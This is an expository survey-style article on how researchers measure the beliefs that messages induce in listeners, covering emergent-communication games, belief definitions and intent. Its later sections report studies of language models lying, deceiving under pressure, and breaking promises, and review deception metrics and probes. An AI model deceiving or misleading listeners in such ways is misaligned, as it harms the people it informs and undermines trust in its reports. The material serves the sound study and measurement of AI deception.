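Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, who built the Language World Model, object to training listeners for influence. They argue that pressure to change short-term behaviour lets the speaker dictate the listener's policy, so that messages become "merely commands". They point out that people take in a lot of information every day and seldom change what they are doing because of it. A useful message may not affect the listener's actions until much later, if at all.

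They instead propose that the listener should act the same way whether it is told about something or sees it for itself, if the speaker is as reliable as the listener's own perception.

Philosophers make a related distinction between indicative signals, which describe how things are, and imperative signals, which direct someone to act. For example, "The coin is on the left" is false if the coin is on the right, while "Open the left box" can be disobeyed but cannot be false. In the basic coin game, symbol A could be either kind of signal, because the same behaviour earns the reward under both readings. A vervet's leopard call could similarly mean "there is a leopard" or "climb a tree".

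In *Convention*, Lewis called a signal indicative if the speaker follows a fixed rule and the listener decides what to do about the signal, and imperative if the speaker decides and the listener follows a fixed rule. The original coin game gives the listener too little to decide for its signals to count as indicative. An experimenter can give the listener more to decide by varying the payoffs.

### Varying the payoffs

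Suppose the listener can either open the left box, earning 1 point if the coin is inside, or take a guaranteed payoff of c points. If it believes with probability p that the coin is in the left box, it expects to earn p points on average by opening it. A listener that maximises its expected reward will open the box when c is below p and take the guaranteed payoff when c is above p. The value of c at which it switches therefore equals p, its degree of belief. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the general point that an optimal agent's switching point reveals its implicit estimates if we know its utility (how much it values each outcome).

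To measure the effect of message A, the experimenter can copy the listener's state just before and just after the message, then offer each copy a range of values for c. An ideal listener would switch at these points:

| Lamp | Before A | After A | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Over the left box | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Over the right box | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

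The three earlier listeners, with beliefs of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, made the same choices in the original game, but each would switch at a different value of c.

A listener that treats message A as a command would open the left box however good the alternative was, but so would a listener that was certain that the coin is on the left. The experimenter can distinguish them by rewarding the listener for opening the empty box instead. After A, a listener that believes the coin is on the left should then open the right box, while one that has learned only "open left" would still open the left box.

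Many trained agents choose partly at random, so they may not switch at a single value of c. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a common model of this behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, in which an agent is more likely to choose better options but does not always do so. When such a listener has two equally valuable options, it chooses each half the time, so the experimenter can estimate p as the value of c at which the listener opens the box in 50 per cent of trials.

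### Untrained payoffs

A listener that has never been offered a guaranteed payoff may not respond to one sensibly. If it refuses 0.9 of a point, it may be very sure of "left", or it may not have learned what the offer means. Reversing the reward has the same problem, because a listener that keeps opening the left box may not have learned the new rule.

Training the listener on the new payoffs can remove this ambiguity but may also change the belief. In the original game, the listener needed to know only which box was more likely to contain the coin. A game with many values of c rewards the listener for tracking the exact probability, so training could create the graded belief that the experimenter meant to measure.

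One compromise is to freeze the speaker and teach the listener about guaranteed payoffs only in rounds without messages, when it has to rely on the lamp. The experimenter then makes the same offers after A. A listener that treats A as evidence about the coin should combine it with the lamp and move its switching point by roughly the amounts in the table. A listener that treats A as a command would still open the left box after A, even though it had learned to weigh the lamp against the offer. This test is close to the standard of Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, because it checks whether the listener uses what it is told the way it uses what it sees. A failure would still be ambiguous, since the listener might hold a belief but be unable to combine it with the new offers.

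### Risk attitudes and unknown values

The calculation also assumes that the listener is risk-neutral, so that a guaranteed half-point is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of one point. If the listener instead values x points at √x, it will switch when √c = p, or c = p². A listener with a belief of 0.75 in "left" will then switch at about 0.56, and the experimenter will underestimate its confidence.

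Making the same offers for both boxes can reveal the problem. A risk-neutral listener with beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25 has switching points that add up to 1. For the risk-averse listener they are 0.56 and 0.06, which add up to 0.62.

A better remedy is to replace the guaranteed c points with a chance c of winning 1 point, using a random device whose odds the listener knows. Both options then yield either 0 or 1 point, so the listener should prefer whichever is more likely to yield the point, whatever its attitude to risk. But the listener must understand the device, which is likely to need more training. Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximise average reward, so a well-trained agent should be roughly risk-neutral for familiar payoffs, but it may not be for unfamiliar ones.

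A harder problem arises if the listener values a point differently depending on where it finds the coin. Suppose it thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the coin, but acts as if a coin on the left were worth 1.5 points and a coin on the right 0.5. Its switching points will be 0.75 and 0.25, the same as those of a listener that values both coins equally and believes the coin is on the left with probability 0.75. No set of offers in this one context can distinguish the two explanations.

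Changes in belief are easier to recover than beliefs themselves. If a risk-neutral listener values a coin on the left at v points, its switching point is v × 0.5 before message A and v × 0.75 after it, so the ratio is 1.5 whatever v is. The logarithm of this ratio, 0.58 bits, is the entry for "left" in Skyrms's vector of informational content, measured here for an actual listener. The method requires v to stay the same when the message arrives.

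Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well an agent's past behaviour reveals its beliefs and predicts what it will do in new situations. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on its behaviour in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone. A belief inferred from a listener's choices under one set of payoffs may therefore leave its choices under other payoffs uncertain.

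### Acting as if a proposition were true

Ward and colleagues (2023) define belief directly in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, as Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. In the coin game, an experimenter compares what the listener does after A with what it does when it can see the coin in the left box. If the listener opens the left box in both cases, it believes "left". The comparison is informative only if the listener would act differently when it saw the coin on the right.

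This definition requires no access to the listener's network and no assumptions about how much the listener values each outcome. It also works for systems that cannot answer questions. But it treats belief as all or nothing, so it counts the listeners with beliefs of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 as believing "left" equally. With the bright lamp, a listener counts as believing "left" after either symbol, even though the probability of "left" is 0.98 after one and 0.73 after the other.

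Under this definition, whether an agent believes something can also depend on the stakes. After A with the lamp dark, the ideal listener opens the left box, so it counts as believing that the coin is there. If the experimenter offers it a guaranteed 0.8 of a point instead, it takes the offer, although it would have opened the box if it had seen the coin inside. It then no longer counts as believing "left", even though its probability for "left" has not changed.

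High stakes can have the opposite effect, making an agent appear to believe something it considers unlikely. Suppose that, after receiving a message, a driving agent assigns a 10 per cent probability to another car being in the junction. It stops, as it would if it had seen the car. The definition implies that it believes the car is there, but it is only taking a precaution. It may be more accurate to say that the agent accepts the proposition as a basis for action.

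Under this definition, a listener can believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true. If the lamp were over the left box in ten separate rounds and the listener received A each time, it would act in each round as though the coin were on the left. But the probability that the coin was on the left in all ten rounds is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the listener should refuse an even bet that it was.

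The definition also does not distinguish reports from commands in the original game. A listener that has learned only to open the left box after A acts just as it would if it could see the coin there, so it counts as believing "left". Requiring the match to hold across many payoffs, including reversed ones, would exclude this listener. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) proposes a similar but broader account, in which an agent that believes a proposition is disposed to reason and act in ways that would be rational if the proposition were true. This disposition covers situations that have not arisen, so experimenters can test it in only a sample of the situations it covers.

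Some philosophers would reject even this broader account as a definition of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts dispositional theories, which define belief by its connection to behaviour, with representational theories, which focus on the internal states that embody it, and notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. A listener could choose correctly under every payoff because its network stored a separate answer for each combination of lamp, symbol and offer. Such a listener could have beliefs about the coin on a dispositional theory. A representational theory would require an internal state that stood for the coin's position, and the listener's choices alone could not establish that it had one.

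## Checking the induced belief against the intended one

A listener may be sure that the coin is on the left without having understood the speaker. To judge whether the message worked, researchers have to compare the listener's belief with the belief the speaker meant to produce, the belief the speaker held, or the truth.

### A mistake, a lie and a misunderstanding

Suppose the speaker in the two-box coin game normally sends A for left and B for right, but sometimes misreads the coin's position or has a reason to mislead. It sends A in all four cases below.

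| Case | Coin | Speaker believes | Intended belief | Listener believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Successful lie | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| Misunderstood truth | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| Misunderstood lie | Right | Right | Left | Right |

After an honest mistake, the listener's belief matches what the speaker intended and believed, but not the truth. After a successful lie, it matches only what the speaker intended. After a misunderstood truth, it matches none of the three. After a misunderstood lie, it matches both the truth and the speaker's own belief. A researcher who checked only for truth would therefore count the misunderstood lie as a success and the honest mistake as a failure, even though the listener formed the intended belief only in the honest mistake.

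In most emergent communication games, researchers don't have to separate these comparisons, because the speaker sees the state correctly and shares the listener's reward. Even then, the listener's belief can differ from the speaker's without any misunderstanding. In the three-box game, a speaker that sends A for both left and right can make the listener only 71 per cent sure of "left", even though the speaker has seen the coin there. The KL divergence from the speaker's belief to the listener's is 0.49 bits. The intended belief should be one that the available messages can produce, which in this case is 0.71 for left and 0.29 for right.

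### Deciding what a network intended

People can often explain what they meant. A network that has invented its own symbols can't, so researchers need a stand-in for its intention.

The simplest stand-in for the intended belief is the target that the researchers assigned. The state-guessing test for translations uses this target when it checks whether the listener picks the state the speaker was in. But training may have given the speaker a different purpose from the one the designers had. For example, the agents that succeeded with random noise were supposed to indicate an object in a photograph, yet their symbols compared shallow features of two images. An assigned target is also a single state, so it doesn't specify how confident the listener should be.

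Some researchers infer intention from the training goal. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* applies the definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, in which Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. In its experiments, language models learned to lie when trained by an evaluator who made systematic mistakes. The paper argues that these lies were intentional because training pushed the models towards being rated truthful, but calls the argument informal.

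A false statement alone is weak evidence of intent to deceive. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) used a language model to score the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises by other models, on a scale from no awareness of deceiving to full strategic awareness. For most models, most of the broken promises fell at the low end. Written reasoning can leave out much of what a network computes, so a low score does not prove that the model did not intend to deceive. Because a transcript does not reveal intent, the audit method *ASSERT* (2026) treats deception as material misrepresentation of the facts supplied to the auditor.

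If an agent can also listen, researchers can estimate the belief it intended to induce by giving it its own message and seeing how it responds. They don't need to know what the symbols mean, and the method also works for lies. A speaker that normally uses A for left, and sends A to mislead, would itself take A to mean left, which is the belief it intended to induce. But the method works only if the agent uses the same code when speaking and listening, which training may not ensure. It can also give the wrong answer when a speaker adapts to its audience. If the speaker has learned that one listener takes B to mean left, it may send B to that listener while taking B to mean right itself.

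The speaker's prediction of what the listener will believe comes closest to the ordinary idea of intention. Researchers could probe the speaker for this prediction or, if the speaker is a language model, ask for it. But many trained speakers may make no such prediction, because they can learn which symbols earn rewards without modelling the listener. A prediction can also include effects that the speaker does not want. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures observers' beliefs before and after accusations in Werewolf, and records changes in suspicion of both the accused and the accuser. An accuser might foresee that its accusation will make others suspect it, without intending that.

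Neither self-reports nor probes reliably reveal the prediction. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models how likely their answer is to be true and, separately, how committed they are to defending it, but cautions that these reports do not directly establish an internal belief. Probes for deceptive intent may have learned to detect false statements instead, so *Position* (2026) tests them on cases where a model makes harmless false statements because its instructions tell it to.

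### Successful misunderstandings

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, measured an agent's intention by the agent's own response. In their game, the speaker sees a state, red or green, and sends a signal to a listener in a separate environment. The listener opens or closes a switch. For each state, one action earns both agents a point and the other loses them one. The rule varies between runs, and the agents are not told what it is. The speaker never sees the action and the listener never sees the state, so they share only the signal and the reward.

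The agents alternate between speaking and listening, and invent signals as they need them. Each agent keeps separate reward totals for the two roles, one for each pair of signal and state when it speaks and one for each pair of signal and action when it listens. It then favours the signal or action with the highest total, with some random exploration during the first 5,000 episodes.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran the two-agent game 1,000 times, with 10,000 episodes in each run. By the end, the pairs earned the full reward and used about two signals. The researchers counted the speaker's intent as met if the speaker, on receiving its own signal, would have taken the same action as the listener. On average, this was true in only 49 per cent of episodes.

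That average combines two different outcomes, or equilibria. In most runs, the speaker's intent was met either almost always or almost never. Kondylidis and colleagues report that each outcome occurred in 40 per cent of runs, but their average and standard deviation (both 0.49) imply that each was closer to half. The table shows the two equilibria for runs in which red calls for opening the switch, with P and Q as the signals.

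| Equilibrium | Agent | Sends for red | Sends for green | Does after P | Does after Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | 1 | P | Q | Opens | Closes |
| Same code | 2 | P | Q | Opens | Closes |
| Opposite codes | 1 | P | Q | Closes | Opens |
| Opposite codes | 2 | Q | P | Opens | Closes |

With opposite codes, agent 1 sends P when it sees red, and agent 2 sends Q when it sees red. In both cases, the listener correctly opens the switch. Every episode earns a point, but each agent would do the wrong thing if it received its own signal.

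Whether this is a misunderstanding depends on how one defines the speaker's intention. If the speaker intends to convey the state it saw, both equilibria work perfectly. An ideal listener who knew the speaker's policy would be certain of the state, and the actual listener always takes the right action for that state. The pair uses a different code in each direction. "Misunderstanding" fits better if the agents assume that a signal means the same thing in both directions. Agent 1 sends P for red and closes the switch when it receives P, so under that assumption it would wrongly conclude that red requires closing the switch.

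The opposite codes caused problems when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 episodes, the average reward was 0.80, which corresponds to the right action in 90 per cent of episodes. Groups that had started with the same code recovered fully, but those with opposite codes generally did not. A newcomer to such a group hears P for red from one agent and P for green from the other, and its records don't show who sent each signal.

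### How far the three-agent rule extends

When three agents all interacted from the start, the speaker's intent was met in 98 per cent of episodes and the average reward was 0.99. A fourth agent could then join without lasting harm. When Kondylidis and colleagues prevented two of the three from interacting, the average reward was still 0.99, but intent was met only half the time. The reward fell after they lifted the restriction and was only 0.71 at the end of the run. Four agents in two groups had the same problem.

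Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents and interaction between every pair. They report the same result for a game with uneven rewards and for one with three states and three actions.

A short argument explains why a third agent helps:

1. Agents 1 and 3 both speak to agent 2. If both succeed, they must send the same code.
2. Agent 3 also speaks to agent 1, so agent 1 must understand the code that agent 3 sends.
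3. Agent 1 therefore understands the code that it sends itself.

With only two agents, nothing links the code an agent sends to the code it understands.

The same argument shows that not every pair needs to interact. Suppose five agents stand in a ring and each interacts only with its two neighbours. Agents 1 and 3 must send the same code because both speak to agent 2, and so must agents 3 and 5 because both speak to agent 4. Agent 5 also speaks to agent 1, so agent 1 must understand the code it sends itself. Full success would therefore require a shared code, even though no three agents all interact with each other. A ring of four could still use two codes. Training might not reach full success in a ring of five, but the example shows that the pattern of links matters more than whether every pair interacts.

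The two conditions would not guarantee a shared code in other games either. Agents that could recognise their partners might learn a separate code for each one, so three agents could all succeed with mismatched codes. But two agents may be enough if their design makes them use the same code for speaking and listening. This is easy to arrange in a reference game, where the speaker describes images and the listener chooses among images. Kondylidis and colleagues limit their claim to agents in separate environments that do not know the reward rule.

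In their game, pairing each agent with a copy of itself would be a simpler way to reveal opposite codes, and it wouldn't require a third agent. An agent with mismatched codes would fail every time.

### Pairing agents with strangers

Pairing an agent with a new partner is a more general test, because success cannot depend on habits that the two agents have developed together. In the experiments of Kondylidis and colleagues, the newcomers had no code of their own and thousands of episodes in which to learn. In a harder version, the partner has trained separately and the two must succeed immediately.

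Cope and Schoots argue that separately trained agents should fail when paired unless they happen to have learned the same code, which is unlikely when many codes are possible. They found that exposing agents to randomly varied codes during training improved their performance with unfamiliar partners. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired separately trained agents in two games. Results were far from optimal under every training method and particularly bad when the partners had trained with different methods.

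If agents from different pairs fail to communicate, that does not show that the original partners misunderstood each other, because each pair may have settled on a different code.

Strangers can do better if the environment favours one code over the others. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), Bullard, Meier and colleagues had agents communicate by moving the joints of a simulated body. Some meanings were more common than others, and movements used energy. An efficient code uses the lowest-energy movements for the most common meanings, so agents that train separately have a reason to arrive at the same one. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) also relies on some meanings being more common than others and on messages using energy. The basic coin game gives agents no such reason to choose the same code,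 because neither symbol uses energy and both positions are equally likely.

Resemblance can also help. In the experiments of Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, a speaker drew an image with a few strokes and a listener picked a matching image from ten candidates. The speaker and listener saw different examples of the same kind of thing, such as two versions of a handwritten digit. Kim trained 16 separate groups at each size and stopped when members understood each other at a fixed rate. Larger groups did much better with strangers:

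| Images | Group size | Success within the group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Small colour photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Small colour photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. An agent in a group of one practised only with itself, so its code can work when the agent is paired with a copy of itself but still fail with almost every other agent.

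Both sides needed variety, since success with strangers rose much more slowly when one listener trained with many speakers or one speaker with many listeners. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to group size, while the number of possible pairs grew with the square of group size. This suggests that the agents were not learning a separate code for each partner.

Drawings from larger groups were also closer to reference sketches made to look like the target, though the drawings still looked highly abstract to people. The less an agent's drawings resembled the reference sketches, the worse it did with strangers (correlations between −0.50 and −0.74). A stranger can use visual resemblance without having learned a convention, so the result may not extend to arbitrary symbols.

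Language models can fail to coordinate even with copies of themselves. When Hayler and colleagues told models in the cat-and-dog game that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse, although a model with a stable idea of what the light should mean could have used it to earn the full 10 points. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the barrier in about 75 per cent of rounds without this information and in only about 5 per cent with it. In the other rounds it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light conveyed nothing about the animal.

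Newer models are not consistently better. More reasoning made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues caution that these failures could come from poor reasoning about the partner's beliefs or from not recognising that no convention exists.

### Putting the same question to both partners

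Questioning the original partners can show whether they understood each other, which a test with strangers cannot. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Illusion of Alignment* for conversations that end in apparent agreement. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to "learn Torch" before debugging some code. The lead means an old version written in the language Lua, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch.

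A language model reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers separately. If two participants choose different answers, they may have a disagreement that did not show in the conversation. In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, the method found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced.

Finding the right questions is difficult. On artificial dialogues with planted disagreements, the best of nine existing models, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 49.5 per cent, and a smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached 51.8 per cent. When the models only listed suspected disagreements, they scored 13.5 points lower on average.

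The "intent met" measure of Kondylidis and colleagues is a simple version of this check, in which both agents answer a single question (open or close?). In richer settings, the agents' answers can also differ because they have separate plans that neither tried to communicate.

### Belief misalignment

When a speaker may be trying to mislead, researchers often compare the listener's belief with the truth. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this kind called belief misalignment. In one task, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. The house may or may not have each of five features, such as a garage or a quiet neighbourhood.

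Let φ be the list of true values, written as ones and zeros, and let b_t be the listener's beliefs after the speaker's t-th statement. The distance ‖φ − b_t‖ adds up the differences over all the features. With n statements, belief misalignment is

M = (1/n) · (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖)

The score is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth than it started, and negative if it ends up closer. An older measure, deceptive regret, adds up every change in belief without considering the truth:

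R = (1/n) · Σ ‖b_t − b_{t−1}‖

An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows the difference. The seller is honest throughout, but the buyer starts with two wrong beliefs.

| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Update 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
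| Update 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Belief misalignment is (0 − 2) / 3, or −0.67, because the buyer ends up better informed. The three updates change six beliefs in total (two, three and one), so deceptive regret is 6 / 3, or 2. Regret in this task usually lies between 0 and 2.5, so the honest seller looks very deceptive by that measure.

Belief misalignment can also detect deception that involves no false statement. In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends the conversation with wrong beliefs about three of the laptop's five features, although the agent has made no clearly false claim.

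To compare the measures with human judgment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. For the other three measures, a language model judged the speaker's statements one at a time.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of statements judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of statements judged false | 0.609 |
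| Average deceptiveness rating | 0.584 |

The lead over deceptive regret is small for a sample of 60 conversations. If each conversation counts as one data point, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. Also, the ratings are of how deceptive the speaker seemed, so a high correlation does not show that the measured beliefs were accurate.

### Whose belief, and compared with what

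In a belief survey, the listener itself answers the questions. Abdulhai and colleagues instead use a separate language model to estimate the listener's beliefs from the conversation and the listener's private information. The estimate is therefore neither the ideal-listener belief nor a direct measurement of the actual one. In the worked examples, each belief is either 0 or 1, so the estimate does not show how confident the listener is.

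The estimates can also be wrong. In one example, a nutritionist recommends exercise as a way to boost energy, and the patient replies, "I see that exercise has its benefits", but prefers not to do any. The final estimate is that the patient believes exercise does not boost energy. This is one of the two wrong beliefs behind a score that Abdulhai and colleagues interpret as moderate deception. The model's estimate may reflect what the patient wanted rather than what the patient believed.

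The measure uses the truth as its standard, so it would give an honest mistake and a successful lie the same score, and would also count a misunderstood truth as deception. Abdulhai and colleagues reduce the first problem by telling the speaker the facts. They acknowledge that the score can be too high if the listener misreads the speaker and too low if the listener is sceptical.

When a listener infers one feature from another, a true statement can mislead them and a false one can make their beliefs more accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a buyer who hears, correctly, that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. If a house is small but has many bedrooms, falsely calling it big could make the buyer's belief about bedrooms more accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues left such connections between features out of their experiments because human raters would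 have found them hard to judge.

### Results for the models tested

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The tasks were selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and dividing a set of items. When the models were not instructed to deceive, their average misalignment score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were highest in the charity task and lowest in the item-division task.

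Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the nutrition score from 0.44 to 0.13. For the 70B version, it raised the house-selling score from 0.20 to 0.67 (the paper's text gives 0.52 in one place). Telling a large Llama model to be honest did not help, since it scored 0.75 when selling houses.

The scale makes these figures hard to interpret. Raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5, and zero means that the listener's accuracy did not change. If Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled that range linearly to between 0 and 1, "no change" would become 0.67. No model averaged above that in the house task, so buyers would typically have finished no worse informed than they started. Comparisons between models would still be valid, but a score of 0.41 would not mean that the speaker had misled the listener.

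The paper's headline percentages need similar care. It reports deception in about 26 per cent of dialogue turns. This figure matches the average share of statements that the language-model judge called deceptive, rather than a measure of belief. The paper also gives a deception "rate" of 43 per cent for models trained on human feedback, which the project page of Abdulhai and colleagues describes as a distance from the truth.

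Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a penalty in reinforcement learning. In the house task, the best method lowered the misalignment score to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the instruction-trained model, a reduction of 77.6 per cent. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though the researchers consider this loss insignificant. They used the same measure for the penalty and the final score, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting errors in the estimated beliefs.

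More recent models can still deceive under pressure. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine frontier language models on 1,532 cases, each with a neutral version and one that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These additions increased deception across models, even those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. *DecepEval* identifies deception from the facts of the task and the model's observable behaviour, so its results don't show how much a listener's beliefs would have changed.
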